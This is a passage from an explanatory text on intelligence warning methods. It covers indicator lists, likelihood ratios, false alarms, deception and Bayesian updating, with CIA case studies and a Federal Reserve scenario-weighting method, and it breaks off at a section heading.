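An indicator's likelihood ratio can also fall to about 1 during a crisis. Zlotnick imagines a big power that threatens a small neighbour and finally invades. A report that troops are moving to the border barely changes the odds of invasion, although historians later see it as strong evidence. "No invasion" covers both a big power that is applying heavy pressure and one that is doing nothing unusual. By the time the troops move, threats and military alerts have all but ruled out the second possibility, and a big power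 applying heavy pressure would also send troops to the border. The report is therefore about as likely without an invasion as with one.

Suppose tanks gather before 95% of invasions, in 95% of months of heavy pressure without an invasion, and in 1% of ordinary months. If 99 of every 100 months without an invasion are ordinary and the other is one of heavy pressure, tanks gather in about 2% of all months without an invasion. They are therefore about 49 times as likely before an invasion. Once a crisis has begun, ordinary months are ruled out, and tanks are equally likely whether or not an invasion follows. A warning staff needs a new list of indicators when a crisis starts, because the signs that revealed the crisis don't help predict how it will end.

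### Checking the list

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, and Randolph Pherson wrote a manual of structured techniques. In the selections from it in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), they warn that an effective set of indicators is harder to develop than it seems. They offer the Indicators Validator as a test of diagnosticity, or how well an indicator distinguishes one future from the others.

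In Pherson Associates' method, analysts write mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a grid and candidate signs down the side. For each cell, they rate how likely the sign would be if that scenario were coming about, on a five-point scale from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". They then sort the signs so that the most diagnostic come first, drop those with few "unlikely" ratings, and check that every scenario still has enough signs of its own. Their example grid compares four ways in which the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba might attack, including an assault on the Taj Hotel with small arms and simultaneous bombings elsewhere. Since all four scenarios include an attack, evidence that the group was planning one would not show which scenario was coming about.

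The procedure removes the tanks and the speech from the commander's list. It is useful because it makes analysts consider a sign under the futures they don't expect, which they seldom do when a report arrives in the middle of a crisis. But the verbal ratings are coarse. "Highly unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If a sign appears before 90% of invasions and is "highly unlikely" otherwise, its likelihood ratio could be 9 or 900.

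The rule for dropping signs can also remove useful ones if applied mechanically. If the staff adds the sabotage campaign from the ministry's matrix as a fourth future, tanks are likely under three futures and unlikely under one, and the rule would drop them for having only one "unlikely" rating. But if power stations are burning and no tanks have gathered, the missing tanks are good evidence for sabotage. Pherson Associates tell analysts to ask whether a sign's presence would rule out a scenario, so a careful group would probably keep the tanks.

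### Military, political and logistic signs

American agencies began to compile indicator lists in the late 1940s, around the time of the Soviet blockade of Berlin. After North Korea's attack in June 1950 surprised them, they set up an interagency Watch Committee, which met at least weekly for most of the next 25 years. Cynthia Grabo, a senior researcher for the committee throughout its existence, draws on that work in *Warning Intelligence* (1987). She uses "indicator" for an activity on the list and "indication" for evidence that the activity is happening.

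Her military questions are concrete: is the adversary mobilising, have units left their home stations, is the army requisitioning transport, and has it imposed unusual security? The answers show what the adversary could do, and how soon. Political signs are much harder to use, because analysts can't count them like tanks and a government can prepare an attack without taking many political steps. The same government can also behave differently from one crisis to the next. The Soviet Union put missiles into Cuba as secretly as it could in 1962, but made no secret of its anger at Prague before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968.

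Grabo nevertheless thinks the political context determines what the adversary intends, since leaders order military preparations for a political purpose. Analysts who understand how much the leaders want something, and what risks they will run for it, are often those who "have warning". She observes that nations judge their adversaries' intentions mainly by the political atmosphere in calm times, but in a crisis give more weight to military preparations, which are harder to hide or explain away.

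She also writes that a massive, sudden build-up beyond any defensive need probably means that the leaders intend to use the force, or at least expect to need it. This seems to contradict Zlotnick's view that troops at the border could be almost undiagnostic, but the two disagree mostly about scale. A government that only wants to frighten its neighbour needs tanks that the neighbour can see. The most diagnostic preparations are the expensive ones that such a government would skip because it doesn't need them, such as taking railways away from the harvest or stocking field hospitals with blood.

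Many of those are logistical, and they tend to come late. Grabo notes that the major deployments, which are the easiest preparations to observe, may be complete well before the supplies arrive. Analysts who watch the troops may therefore warn of an imminent attack too early, while those who wait for the supplies will have less time to give warning. On the commander's list, the call-up comes three weeks before the blood, but its likelihood ratio is only about a ninth as large.

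A fixed threshold, such as fifteen indicators out of twenty, is a poor basis for giving warning. Grabo calls such pictures of the process simplistic. In her experience, agencies hardly ever reach a point at which the accumulated indications prove that an attack is coming. They issue a series of warnings, with varying confidence, as the evidence changes. A count would also give the president's speech the same weight as the blood supplies. And one order can set off many indicators. A large exercise cancels leave, moves fuel and fills the railways, so ten indicators may amount to a single piece of evidence. Combining signs that depend on one another is a problem for the updating step.

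Instead, Grabo recommends a chronology that mixes military and political events and includes unexplained oddities. Analysts can use it to work out when the adversary's leaders might have made their decisions. She thinks the most accurate warnings come from people who have followed the evidence for weeks or months, because watch officers who handle only the latest reports can't know what is unusual. She draws on long experience and historical cases, and doesn't compare analysts who counted indicators with analysts who didn't.

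### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a good indicator appears before 90% of attacks and in only 10% of quiet months, and attacks come in 2% of months, or about one every four years. In 1,000 months there are 20 attacks, and the indicator appears before 18 of them. It also appears in 98 of the 980 quiet months. So 18 of the 116 months with the indicator, or about 16%, end in an attack.

When the sign appears, the chance of an attack is only about 16%. The sign's likelihood ratio of 9 is respectable, but the odds of an attack beforehand were only 1 to 49. Many people would have guessed 90%, but that is the chance of seeing the sign if an attack is coming, and the commander needs the chance of an attack once the sign has been seen.

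An alarm that is false more than five times in six can still be useful. As before, preparing for a month costs 5 units and an attack on an unprepared country costs 100. Over the 1,000 months, a commander who never prepares loses 2,000 units, and one who always prepares spends 5,000. One who prepares only when the sign appears spends 580 and loses 200 in the two attacks that come without it, for a total of 780. But if attacks come in only 0.2% of months, the chance of attack when the sign appears is 1.8%. That is below the 5% threshold, so the commander should not prepare on this sign alone.

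The staff should improve the sign by reducing false alarms. If the sign appeared before every attack, the chance of an attack after an alarm would rise only from 16% to 17%. If it appeared in 1% of quiet months instead of 10%, the chance would rise to 65%. The staff might achieve this by counting only troops that carry live ammunition, but a stricter definition will probably also miss some attacks.

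The arithmetic assumes that people respond to the hundredth alarm as they did to the first. Grabo illustrates how this can fail with the German attack on Western Europe in 1940, which Hitler repeatedly postponed, often at the last minute. The Dutch military attaché in Berlin received some of the warnings from the deputy to Admiral Canaris, the head of German military intelligence. The deputy's warnings were correct when he gave them, but each postponement made the next warning less credible, and neither the French nor the Dutch alerted their forces for the real attack on 10 May.

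Officials had counted these as false alarms when the attack had only been late. For each alarm, a warning staff could record whether the preparations were real and, separately, whether the attack came on the date given. Grabo considers timing among the hardest things to predict. Weather, missing supplies, a mediator's visit or a leaked date can delay an army that intends to attack, so a delay is not a reason to relax.

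The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid based on more than two dozen surprises between 1939 and 2010, lists reluctance to warn among the barriers inside intelligence agencies. Analysts worry about raising false alarms, being wrong, and annoying their superiors. If they respond by waiting for a stronger sign, they raise the threshold for warning without telling the commander, who may have wanted to hear about a 16% chance.

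It is better for analysts to report the probability of an attack and for commanders to choose the threshold for acting on it. Grabo thinks that even a 10% estimate of an attack on Pearl Harbor in early December 1941 would probably have led the US Navy to disperse its fleet. She also rejects always reporting the worst case, since it makes every warning sound alike. Commanders can manage frequent alarms by responding to weak signs with limited measures. A 16% chance might justify extra reconnaissance flights and cancelled leave, while a general mobilisation waits for a stronger sign, such as the movement of blood supplies.

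### Deception and unreliable reports

The analysis so far ignores that an enemy can change its preparations once it knows which signs its opponent watches. An army can read textbooks on warning, and Pherson Associates caution that targets learn the indicators and adapt. An enemy can hide a sign, which lowers the table's probability of seeing it before an invasion, or fake it, which raises the probability of seeing it in an exercise. If the neighbour started sending blood to field hospitals in 40% of its exercises, the ratio would fall from 40 to 2.

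Successful ruses are often simple. Grabo's examples include describing a deployment as an exercise and offering negotiations on the eve of an attack, and she says that nations fall for tricks they already know. Deception works best when it exploits what the other side already believes. Governments rarely manage to hide their long-term aims, but they do better at persuading the victim that they are still pursuing them by political means, which is often what the victim hopes.

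The obvious defence against deception is to rely on signs that are hard to fake and hard to hide. The neighbour can easily announce an exercise, but a call-up takes workers out of factories even if it is a bluff. The staff can also ask what an enemy would expect it to be watching. The Defense Intelligence Agency's primer adds some routine questions, such as whether the target knows about the satellites overhead and when they collect images. It recommends asking about deception while checking each source and report, because agencies too often leave the subject to a separate review.

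Analysts can also be too suspicious. Grabo notes that abundant evidence can make analysts doubt an attack, because they reason that an enemy planning a surprise would never be so obvious. An analyst who treats hidden preparations as deception and open preparations as a bluff learns nothing from either. To avoid this, the staff can write down beforehand an estimate of how often each sign would appear in a bluff, and keep to that estimate when the sign appears.

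Ordinary bad reporting weakens a sign considerably. Suppose the news about blood comes from a source who, one time in ten, would send that report whatever the facts. The report then has an 82% chance of arriving before an invasion and a 12% chance during an exercise, so the ratio between the two drops from 40 to about 7. The strongest signs lose the most because their strength depends on almost never appearing by mistake.

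Zlotnick also warns that analysts judge whether a report is accurate partly by whether it fits what they already believe. Before the Cuban missile crisis, refugees claimed to have seen objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything as foolish as putting missiles in Cuba would have doubted the refugees. The Defense Intelligence Agency tells analysts to assess the source and the information separately, since a good source can pass on third-hand gossip and a poor one can occasionally be right. But an analyst who is sure the Soviet Union would not send missiles can still give the information a low rating.

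### Signs that nobody saw

A blank on the list can mean that the event did not happen or that nobody looked. If collectors would spot the blood 90% of the time when it was there, the lack of a report makes an invasion about 3.5 times less likely relative to an exercise. If they would spot it only 10% of the time, the lack of a report makes almost no difference. The staff should therefore record when each collector last looked and how likely that look was to detect the event if it had happened. A drop in reports can also be a bad sign, because an army that has finished preparing produces fewer new ones, and Grabo warns about a lull before the attack.

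Grabo and most of the historians she cites blame missed attacks more on analysis than on collection, though she agrees that poor collection causes some failures. Agencies often respond to a missed attack by demanding more collection. She thinks the Americans could have avoided the disaster at Pearl Harbor by using all their available reconnaissance aircraft to search for the Japanese fleet. They had not judged the threat serious enough to do so. A good list of indicators gives collectors something definite to search for, so that the staff can ask for photographs of a particular railway yard on a particular day.

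### Late signs and old lists

Warning staffs distinguish tactical warning, which comes when forces are already moving or can't be recalled, from strategic warning, which leaves time for countermeasures. Radio silence gives the commander only tactical warning. When the most diagnostic sign is also the latest, the staff can look for the earlier steps that made it possible, such as ordering blood bags and training extra medics. These earlier signs will have lower likelihood ratios, but a slightly stronger suspicion is enough to justify sending someone to look.

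Evidence also loses value as it ages. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was defensive. Zlotnick argues that even an honest assurance doesn't bind a government for ever, because governments make new decisions. A January report on the neighbour's intentions is therefore weaker evidence of its intentions in February. Analysts can set an expiry date when they record a sign, or review the whole file every few weeks. Evidence of physical facts, such as a new bridge, stays valid longer than evidence of intentions.

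Some events should not be listed as symptoms of a future, because they can change how likely that future is. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles into Cuba. He wanted to discourage the shipment, so his warning might have made it less likely. An analyst who mechanically treated the warning as a symptom would have raised the odds, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to give it if missiles were coming. In the border example, the neighbour may call up reservists because the commander did so last week. Grabo therefore wants analysts to know what their own side is doing, though governments do not always tell them in a crisis.

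A list of indicators can become outdated. Analysts tend to build it from the previous attack, and an enemy that has changed its weapons or studied past attacks may skip half the steps. An attack using drones launched from lorries, for example, might need no bridging units. Pherson Associates warn that an outdated list encourages analysts to discard new evidence and gives their readers false comfort. Like the CIA, they recommend reviewing the list regularly. A practical way is to ask a few officers to plan an attack that would trigger none of the indicators.

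The CIA also advises analysts to pay attention to anomalies, facts that fit no current explanation, because early clues to a surprise are often isolated and fragmentary. This is sensible, but the supporting study looked only at surprises. It can show that anomalies often came before them, but not how many anomalies were followed by nothing, which the false-alarm calculation also requires. An anomaly is therefore a good reason to collect more information, but seldom to mobilise.

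Some dangers also have no steps to list. The CIA separates sudden hostile acts, in which one actor carries out a plan, from "system shocks" such as the fall of the Shah of Iran, in which many people act and nobody is in control. A spy can look for the fuel an invading army needs, but a revolution may need only a crowd that stays in the streets. For system shocks, the CIA suggests regular "stability audits" of what is holding a state together and whether it is weakening.

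### Machines that watch

In the CIA's research on Bayes' theorem, analysts judged the likelihood ratio of each item of evidence, and a computer multiplied the ratios and kept track of the odds. Analysts still had to read the reports, which was often the bottleneck. Grabo describes crises in which they never got to much of the material, including foreign newspapers that nobody had yet translated. Language models can now read such newspapers and match their contents to a list of indicators.

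The same false-alarm arithmetic applies to programs that screen reports. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive each day and 10 matter. A program that catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will pass on about 109 reports. Analysts will have far less to read, but they will miss one relevant report a day, and most of what they see will still be irrelevant. Even a relevant report may not be diagnostic. A program can correctly flag every mention of tanks near the frontier without helping the commander judge which future is coming, if the tanks are equally likely to be there in all of them.

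Automated counting also creates opportunities for deception. If a foreign ministry knows that software is counting references to peace talks in its country's newspapers, it can plant as many as it likes. The remedy, as with human sources, is to give little weight to evidence that is easy to fake and to trace reports to their origin, since a thousand articles may repeat one press release.

Testing such systems is difficult for reasons that Zlotnick saw long before language models existed. Researchers can replay an old crisis, but they must keep their knowledge of the outcome out of the judgements. This is harder with a language model, because its training data may include histories of the crisis, and it may identify the crisis even with the names removed. They can instead run the system on current events, whose outcomes are not yet known. But next week usually looks like this week, so a program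 that never gives a warning will be right nearly every time. Researchers would have to watch many borders for years to collect enough surprises for a fair test.

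## Updating which future is becoming more likely

The commander's staff now has three futures and a list of signs that distinguish them. Reports will come in for weeks, and someone has to tell the commander every morning how likely each future is. The staff can count the signs that have appeared. It can read all the reports and give an overall impression, as most intelligence analysts do. Or it can estimate how probable each sign would be under each future and combine the estimates with Bayes' rule.

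### The rule for several futures

Comparing odds works well for two futures at a time. With three or more it is easier to update the whole set at once. The staff starts with the probability of each future before the new sign, which statisticians call the prior. It multiplies each prior by the probability of seeing the sign if that future were coming about. Then it divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 100%. These results are the posteriors, and they serve as the priors for the next sign. For futures H₁ to Hₙ and a sign E, the rule is:

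P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) ÷ [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(E | Hₙ)]

Here P(E | Hᵢ) means the probability of E if Hᵢ is true.

Suppose a drone crew films one field hospital near the frontier receiving blood. The staff earlier put the chance of blood reaching the field hospitals in general at 2%, 20% and 80% under the three futures. A delivery to a single hospital is weaker evidence, because an army might stock one to make an exercise realistic, so the staff uses 10%, 50% and 90% for this sighting.

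| | Exercise | Incursion | Invasion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Probability of the sighting | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | |
| Product | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Posterior | 27% | 38% | 35% | 100% |

The hospital fits an invasion best, but an incursion is now the most likely future because it started out twice as probable as an invasion. A commander who considered only which future the sighting fitted best would have wrongly chosen invasion. The sum, 0.26, is the probability the staff should have given the sighting before it happened. The posteriors depend only on the ratios between the three likelihood estimates, so 1%, 5% and 9% would have produced the same result. The staff can therefore be imprecise about how often armies stock hospitals, as long as it correctly estimates how much more often they do so in one future than in another.

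Counting signs is Bayes' rule with every sign given the same strength and the priors ignored. On the staff's earlier estimates, tanks at the frontier, a threatening speech and a call-up of reservists would together cut the chance of an exercise from 70% to 48%, and all of that drop comes from the call-up. The hospital alone would cut it from 70% to 27%, but a staff that counts signs would score it as one and the other three signs as three in total.

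### How far intuition moves

Overall judgment does better than counting indicators, since an experienced analyst may notice that two reports come from one source. But nobody else can see how the analyst weighed the evidence, and experiments in the 1960s suggested that people revise their estimates too little when they get new information.

Zlotnick's 1967 article *A Theorem for Prediction* describes the work at the University of Michigan that persuaded the CIA to try the calculation. Students drew poker chips from a box that was either 60% red and 40% blue or the reverse, putting each chip back. A red chip has a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2 in favour of the mostly red box, and a blue chip has the same ratio in favour of the other, so one cancels the other. After 12 reds and 8 blues, the four extra reds give odds of (3/2)⁴, or slightly better than 5 to 1. After 56 reds and 44 blues, the odds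 are (3/2)¹², or about 130 to 1. The students grew more confident as they drew more chips, but not nearly as confident as these odds justified.

Other subjects read a series of invented events and judged whether they pointed to peace or to one of five wars. They gave likelihood ratios for each event and also stated their own overall odds. When their ratios multiplied out to odds of 19 to 1 for a war (95%), they typically said 2 to 1 (67%). When the ratios came to 19 to 1 for peace, they said about 6 to 1 (86%).

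Zlotnick thought this showed that people draw conclusions inconsistent with their own reading of the evidence. That is clearly right for the poker chips, since the draws are independent and anyone can work out the ratio. It is less clear for the wars, where some of the gap may have been reasonable because events in a crisis are related. A subject who senses that the fifth threatening speech adds little to the fourth should revise their estimate by less than the full product of the ratios.

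### Counting one fact twice

Suppose the film of the hospital reaches the staff twice, once from the drone crew and once in an ally's daily summary, and an officer enters both as separate evidence. Multiplying by the likelihoods of 10%, 50% and 90% a second time, then rescaling so the results total 100%, gives 5% for an exercise, 36% for an incursion and 59% for an invasion. The estimated chance of invasion rises by 24 points without any new evidence.

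A careful officer would catch that mistake, but most dependence between signs is harder to spot. Suppose the army then calls up medics, which the staff would expect in 10% of exercises, 50% of incursions and 90% of invasions. If the staff treats the call-up as independent of the hospital, it again arrives at 5%, 36% and 59%. But an army that has set up a hospital needs medics to run it, whatever it is planning. The staff should instead estimate how probable the call-up is under each future, given that the hospital is already there. If those probabilities are 60%, 80% and 95%, the posteriors become 20%, 39% and 41%.

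Judging how probable a sign is under a given future gets harder with each new sign. The staff would have to judge the tenth in light of the nine before it, which nobody can do reliably. When the CIA's analysts replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis, they used a cruder rule and merged items so similar that counting them separately would have counted the same evidence twice. They treated successive photographs of the same anti-aircraft missile site as one item, and did the same with broadcasts on a single propaganda theme. They also counted events rather than reports. Before 1962, agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, none of which aerial photography confirmed. Entering each one would have let the most reported subject outweigh all the other evidence.

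Each unit then got a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating, the estimated chance that the reporting was accurate. The analysts used the rating as an exponent, so a report rated 0.5 counted for the square root of its ratio. Signs of friction between Cuba and the Soviet Union were slightly less likely if missiles were coming, at 1 to 1.2, with a reliability of 0.8. Boasts that Cuba would soon be a "buckle" in a belt of bases were somewhat more likely, at 1.5 to 1, with a reliability of 0.5. Together they move odds of 10 to 1 against missiles to about 9.4 to 1 against. Most evidence in a real crisis probably shifts the odds only slightly, as these two items do.

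For the refugees' stories, Zlotnick asked how much more likely they would be to appear if missiles were on the way than if they were not. He set aside whether the stories were true, because any rating of their reliability would have been a guess at the question he was trying to answer.

Merging related evidence can leave few units, and the starting odds then largely determine the final odds. Collection on Cuba, for example, was massive but covered few separate subjects. The commander's two staffs began with a 2% and a 30% chance of invasion. If both divide the remainder between exercise and incursion in the commander's proportions, the hospital raises their estimates to 9% and 67%. They agree exactly on what the hospital means, but the gap between them grows from 28 to 58 percentage points. Both estimates are now above the 5% at which preparing is worthwhile, so the commander no longer has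 to choose between them to decide whether to prepare.

Zlotnick proposed that analysts in this position report how much the evidence has shifted the odds since a given date and make only modest claims about the final figure. He also wanted them to repeat the calculation with different ratios to see whether any reasonable reading of the evidence would overturn the conclusion.

Acts by the commander's own side can change the enemy's plans. For these, Zlotnick suggested asking what the odds of an attack would be after the act if they had been even before it. Those odds serve as the likelihood ratio. This works, but it brings back the overall judgment that the method was meant to avoid.

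### Replaying Cuba and Korea

The CIA's 1967 replay of the Cuban case put the odds as of January 1962 at 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union sending strategic missiles. Adding the evidence piece by piece brought the odds to 3 to 1 against by mid-September, when the real analysts published an estimate that also judged it unlikely. The odds were even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before a U-2 spy plane photographed the missiles.

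The fragmentary evidence had multiplied the odds by ten. But an analyst who had started at 100 to 1 against, because the Soviet Union had never sent such weapons to any country, would still have been at 10 to 1 against by October.

The agency did the same for China's entry into the Korean War. *bayes theorem at the cia* (2020) describes a 1968 agency report that compared three hypotheses, which were that more than 100,000 Chinese troops would cross the Yalu River to fight, that China would intervene on a smaller scale, and that it would send no combat troops. The researchers took the wording that an analyst would probably have used on 15 September 1950 and converted it into numbers with a table in which "probably not" was 0.3 and "almost certainly not" was 0.1. This gave the hypotheses starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. By mid-November the probability of the first hypothesis had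 risen to 0.75, a 27-fold increase in the odds. Censors have removed most of the evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't check which events produced the rise. Chinese troops had begun crossing the Yalu in October and had fought American units by early November, so much of what the calculation was forecasting had already happened.

The event did occur in both replays, and hindsight may have influenced the choice of evidence. A method that raised the probability of disaster in every crisis would also have done well on Cuba and Korea. The test would need to include replays of crises in which the feared event did not happen, and the analysts would have to be unable to tell these from the others.

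### Six analysts and a war that did not come

In August 1969, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. The agency asked six senior analysts, each from a different office, to track the danger by two methods through September. Fisk described the experiment in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (1972).

On 30 August the six analysts put the probability of attack at 0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.85. For the conventional method, they gave a new figure every week. For the Bayesian method, they first listed the events of the past week that had influenced them, including things that had not happened, such as a call-up of Soviet reservists. The organisers merged these into a master list that covered every analyst's events without duplicates. For example, one analyst listed a Soviet diplomatic probe of American reactions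 and another listed a war-related contact between Soviet and American officials, and the organisers combined the two into a single entry. Fisk admits that it was sometimes difficult to make the list both complete and free of overlaps.

The analysts then estimated, for every event on the list, how probable it would have been if an attack was coming and if it wasn't. They also estimated the probability that the event had taken place, because some of them disputed each other's facts. A modified form of Bayes' rule turned these estimates into a new probability of attack for each analyst, which became that analyst's starting point for the following week.

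Throughout September, the calculated probability was below the intuitive one for five of the six analysts and above it for the sixth, who had started at 0.85. The Soviet Union did not attack, so an official would have done better to rely on the five analysts' calculations.

Bayes' rule shows that this result is very weak evidence for the calculation over intuition. Suppose the intuitive estimate of the chance of war was 20% and the calculated one was 10%. A quiet September had an 80% chance if the intuitive estimate was right and a 90% chance if the calculated one was, a likelihood ratio of 9 to 8 in favour of the calculation. Had war broken out, the ratio would have been 2 to 1 in favour of intuition. The six analysts do not provide six independent tests, because they were all watching the same September. Halving every intuitive estimate would also have passed the test. Advocates of the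 method predicted that its estimates would have been higher than the intuitive ones if an attack had been coming, but the experiment did not test this.

Some of the gap between 0.20 and 0.85 could also have come from analysts picturing different events. Fisk describes the hypothesis in one place as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities, in another as a nuclear attack and elsewhere as a war.

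Fisk was impressed by the record the method left. Before the experiment, one analyst would accuse another of ignoring crucial facts, the other would deny it, and nobody could settle the matter. Afterwards it was clear, for example, that the analyst with the highest estimate had treated the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's visit to Peking that September as irrelevant, while another had taken it as a strong sign that there would be no war, so an official could at least ask both why. Fisk did not claim that the method forecast better, and he pointed out that the theorem is a truism that does not guarantee good warnings from analysts' guesses.

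### The CIA's regular reports

In late 1973 the agency began using the method for weekly reports on whether North Vietnam would launch a major offensive. The CIA (1974) reviewed the series after it ended in June. Most participants had spent between half an hour and two hours a week on the reports. Their own judgment tended to follow the calculation one or two weeks later, and several complained at first that the formula had lowered their estimates to levels that made them uncomfortable. The CIA took their later acceptance as a sign that the method corrects natural caution. But the analysts could see their estimates on a published graph, and people may come to accept a number simply because they keep seeing it. No major offensive came while the series was running, and the one that ended the war began the following spring.

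Schweitzer's Middle East series is the best documented. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes reports that ran from autumn 1974 to June 1976 and compared four hypotheses, each covering the next 30 days:

- Syria, Israel and Egypt plan no major hostilities.
- Syria plans to attack Israel, alone or with other Arab states.
- Israel plans to attack one or more Arab states.
- Egypt plans to disavow its disengagement agreement with Israel.

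Analysts generally gave the peaceful hypothesis a starting probability of 0.7 to 0.95. In each round they submitted the items they thought relevant, a coordinator merged these into one list without the contributors' names, and each analyst rated the whole list independently.

Schweitzer gives an example with one item of evidence and two hypotheses. An analyst thinks there is a 0.10 chance that Israel is planning an offensive against Syria. Jerusalem Radio then reports the Israeli finance minister as saying that the economy is one of war and scarcity, not of peace and prosperity. The analyst judges that he would say this with probability 0.99 if an offensive was coming and 0.80 if it wasn't. The new probability is 0.099 ÷ (0.099 + 0.72), or 0.12. This small increase seems about right, since the minister may only have wanted to defend his budget. But eleven such remarks, if treated as independent,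 would push the probability above a half, and a government that has settled on a phrase can easily repeat it eleven times in a month.

He lists the method's limits more frankly than most advocates do. The four hypotheses were not quite mutually exclusive, since Egypt could abandon its agreement while Syria prepared to attack, but the formula treats them as if they were, so evidence for one lowers the probability of the other. They also did not cover every possibility. An analyst must never enter a probability of zero, because zero times anything is zero and no later evidence can raise it. The conversion table from the Korean replay would have caused the same problem, because it put "certainly not" at 0.0. One in a thousand is a safer figure for a future that seems almost impossible.

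The 30-day window moved forward each day, so old evidence went stale. Schweitzer's team dropped it and recalculated from the starting probabilities, which it occasionally updated. The Vietnam series had a fixed deadline because the weather was likely to change the situation after about the end of June. With a fixed deadline, each day without an attack lowers the probability of one, even if no reports arrive. For example, if an attack has a 30% chance of coming within 90 days and is equally likely on each of them, then after 60 days without an attack, 10 of the 30 percentage points remain, against 70 for no attack. The chance has fallen to 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%.

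This kind of silence was the hardest evidence to enter. Agencies seldom report that nothing happened, so the Vietnam estimates did not change in slow weeks, even when an analyst thought the lull meant something. Schweitzer's remedy was to add an item for the probability, under each hypothesis, that only the reported events would occur and be seen. In the border case, the staff might put the chance of a week with no new preparations at 80% before an exercise, 60% before an incursion and 30% before an invasion. One such week after the hospital would move the estimates for exercise, incursion and invasion from 27%, 38% and 35% to 39%, 42% and 19%.

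Some analysts also cheated in the early studies, which printed names beside the lines, by choosing ratios to bend back a line when they disliked where it was heading. Schweitzer took the names off the calculated chart and gave the analysts a separate, named chart for their hunches. Most readers of the Vietnam reports had preferred named estimates, arguing that accountability led to more careful work. Both views may be right, in which case the agency had to choose between less careful ratings without names and more slanted ones with them.

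None of the hostilities that the series tracked took place. Schweitzer says that it correctly predicted these non-events and that its estimates shifted towards peace before the analysts' intuition did, but he concedes that its predictive value could not be known until one of the attacks happened during a series. CIA's *Sino-Soviet Relations* (1977), the 23rd progress report, shows that the agency was still calculating the chances of a Sino-Soviet war in July 1977. The method suited slow-moving questions with plenty of evidence. Schweitzer's reports were at least three days old when readers got them, and in a crisis the analysts would have been too busy to fill in the ratings.

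### Weighting stories against a statistical forecast

Central banks have recently tried to get probabilities for scenarios without asking anyone to rate evidence. US Federal Reserve staff give the interest-rate committee several scenarios for the economy without probabilities, along with a probability distribution for growth that isn't tied to any scenario. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect the two, and *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) develops it further.

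The method turns each scenario into a probability distribution for next year's growth. The staff usually publishes only one figure for an alternative scenario, so the 2026 version takes the distribution around the baseline forecast and shifts it until its middle is at that figure. The method then combines the distributions in a weighted mixture and adjusts the weights until the mixture is as similar as possible to a separate forecast, called the reference. The measure of similarity is, roughly, how often an observer shown one growth figure would attribute it to the wrong distribution, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two are identical. New evidence changes the reference, which in turn changes the weights on the scenarios.

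The December 2007 scenarios, from just before the financial crisis, show how much the choice of reference forecast matters. A forecast by New York Fed staff implied a 25% chance that the economy would shrink in 2008, while a survey of professional forecasters implied 7%.

| Scenario | Growth in 2008 | Weight, New York Fed reference | Weight, survey reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
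| Greater housing correction | 0.9% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| More room to grow | 1.9% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Greater cost pressure | 1.2% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Interest rates as markets expected | 1.6% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Adrian and colleagues say that the weights measure relative fit. They become probabilities only if one model generates the reference and all the scenarios, and if the scenarios are mutually exclusive and cover every case. Treating the weights as probabilities would suggest that a housing slump was nearly impossible in the year that one helped to cause the banking crisis. The housing slump scenario got almost no weight because its growth figure was so close to the baseline's that it added nothing to the mixture. The equal weights at the top of each column come from a rule that no scenario may outweigh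 the baseline.

The mismatch that remains after weighting the scenarios is arguably more useful than the weights. In the 2025 version, the researchers measured the 2007 set of scenarios as 28–29% incomplete, compared with about 9% for the December 2018 set, mainly because none of the 2007 scenarios was severe enough. They also added an artificial "backstop" scenario, a deliberately wide distribution with no story, which received 27% of the weight in 2007 and 8% in 2018. A large weight on the backstop is a sign that the staff should write a new scenario.

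A defence ministry would first need an outcome that it can put on a scale, as growth is. On the border this might be how far the army has advanced after a month. The staff would have to say how that distance varies within each future, since incursions can fail and invasions can stall:

| Advance after a month | Exercise | Incursion | Invasion | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 0% | 72% |
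| Up to 20 km | 0% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| More than 20 km | 0% | 10% | 60% | 8% |

If a panel of outside experts supplies the reference column, weights of 70%, 20% and 10% reproduce it exactly. If the panel later changes its figures to 50%, 30% and 20%, the weight on invasion rises to about 30%. The staff could call these weights probabilities only if the panel agreed with the staff's view of how each future would unfold.

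The reference is the hard part, because border crises are too rare to provide decades of data like the Federal Reserve's. Adrian and colleagues accept any reference the user trusts, including a judgmental one, so the ministry could use the panel or a crowd forecast, but the weights would only be as good as that forecast. Where people disagree about the reference, they recommend reporting the weights under each and treating the spread as a measure of doubt. In 2007, that would have meant giving the committee a range of 1% to 24% for the credit crunch.

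The ministry would also need to measure a second outcome, such as attacks on power stations, because the sabotage campaign takes no ground and so looks the same as an exercise when measured by distance alone. Adrian and colleagues had a similar problem in the 2018 set, where one scenario had the same growth as the baseline but higher inflation. They had to leave it out until they added inflation to the analysis, and then it received a weight of only 0.006. Each scenario also assumes a particular response by the central bank, and the weights hold only on that assumption. Because mobilising the army might deter the attack or provoke it, the commander's staff would need separate distributions with and without mobilisation.

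## Linking indicators to decisions

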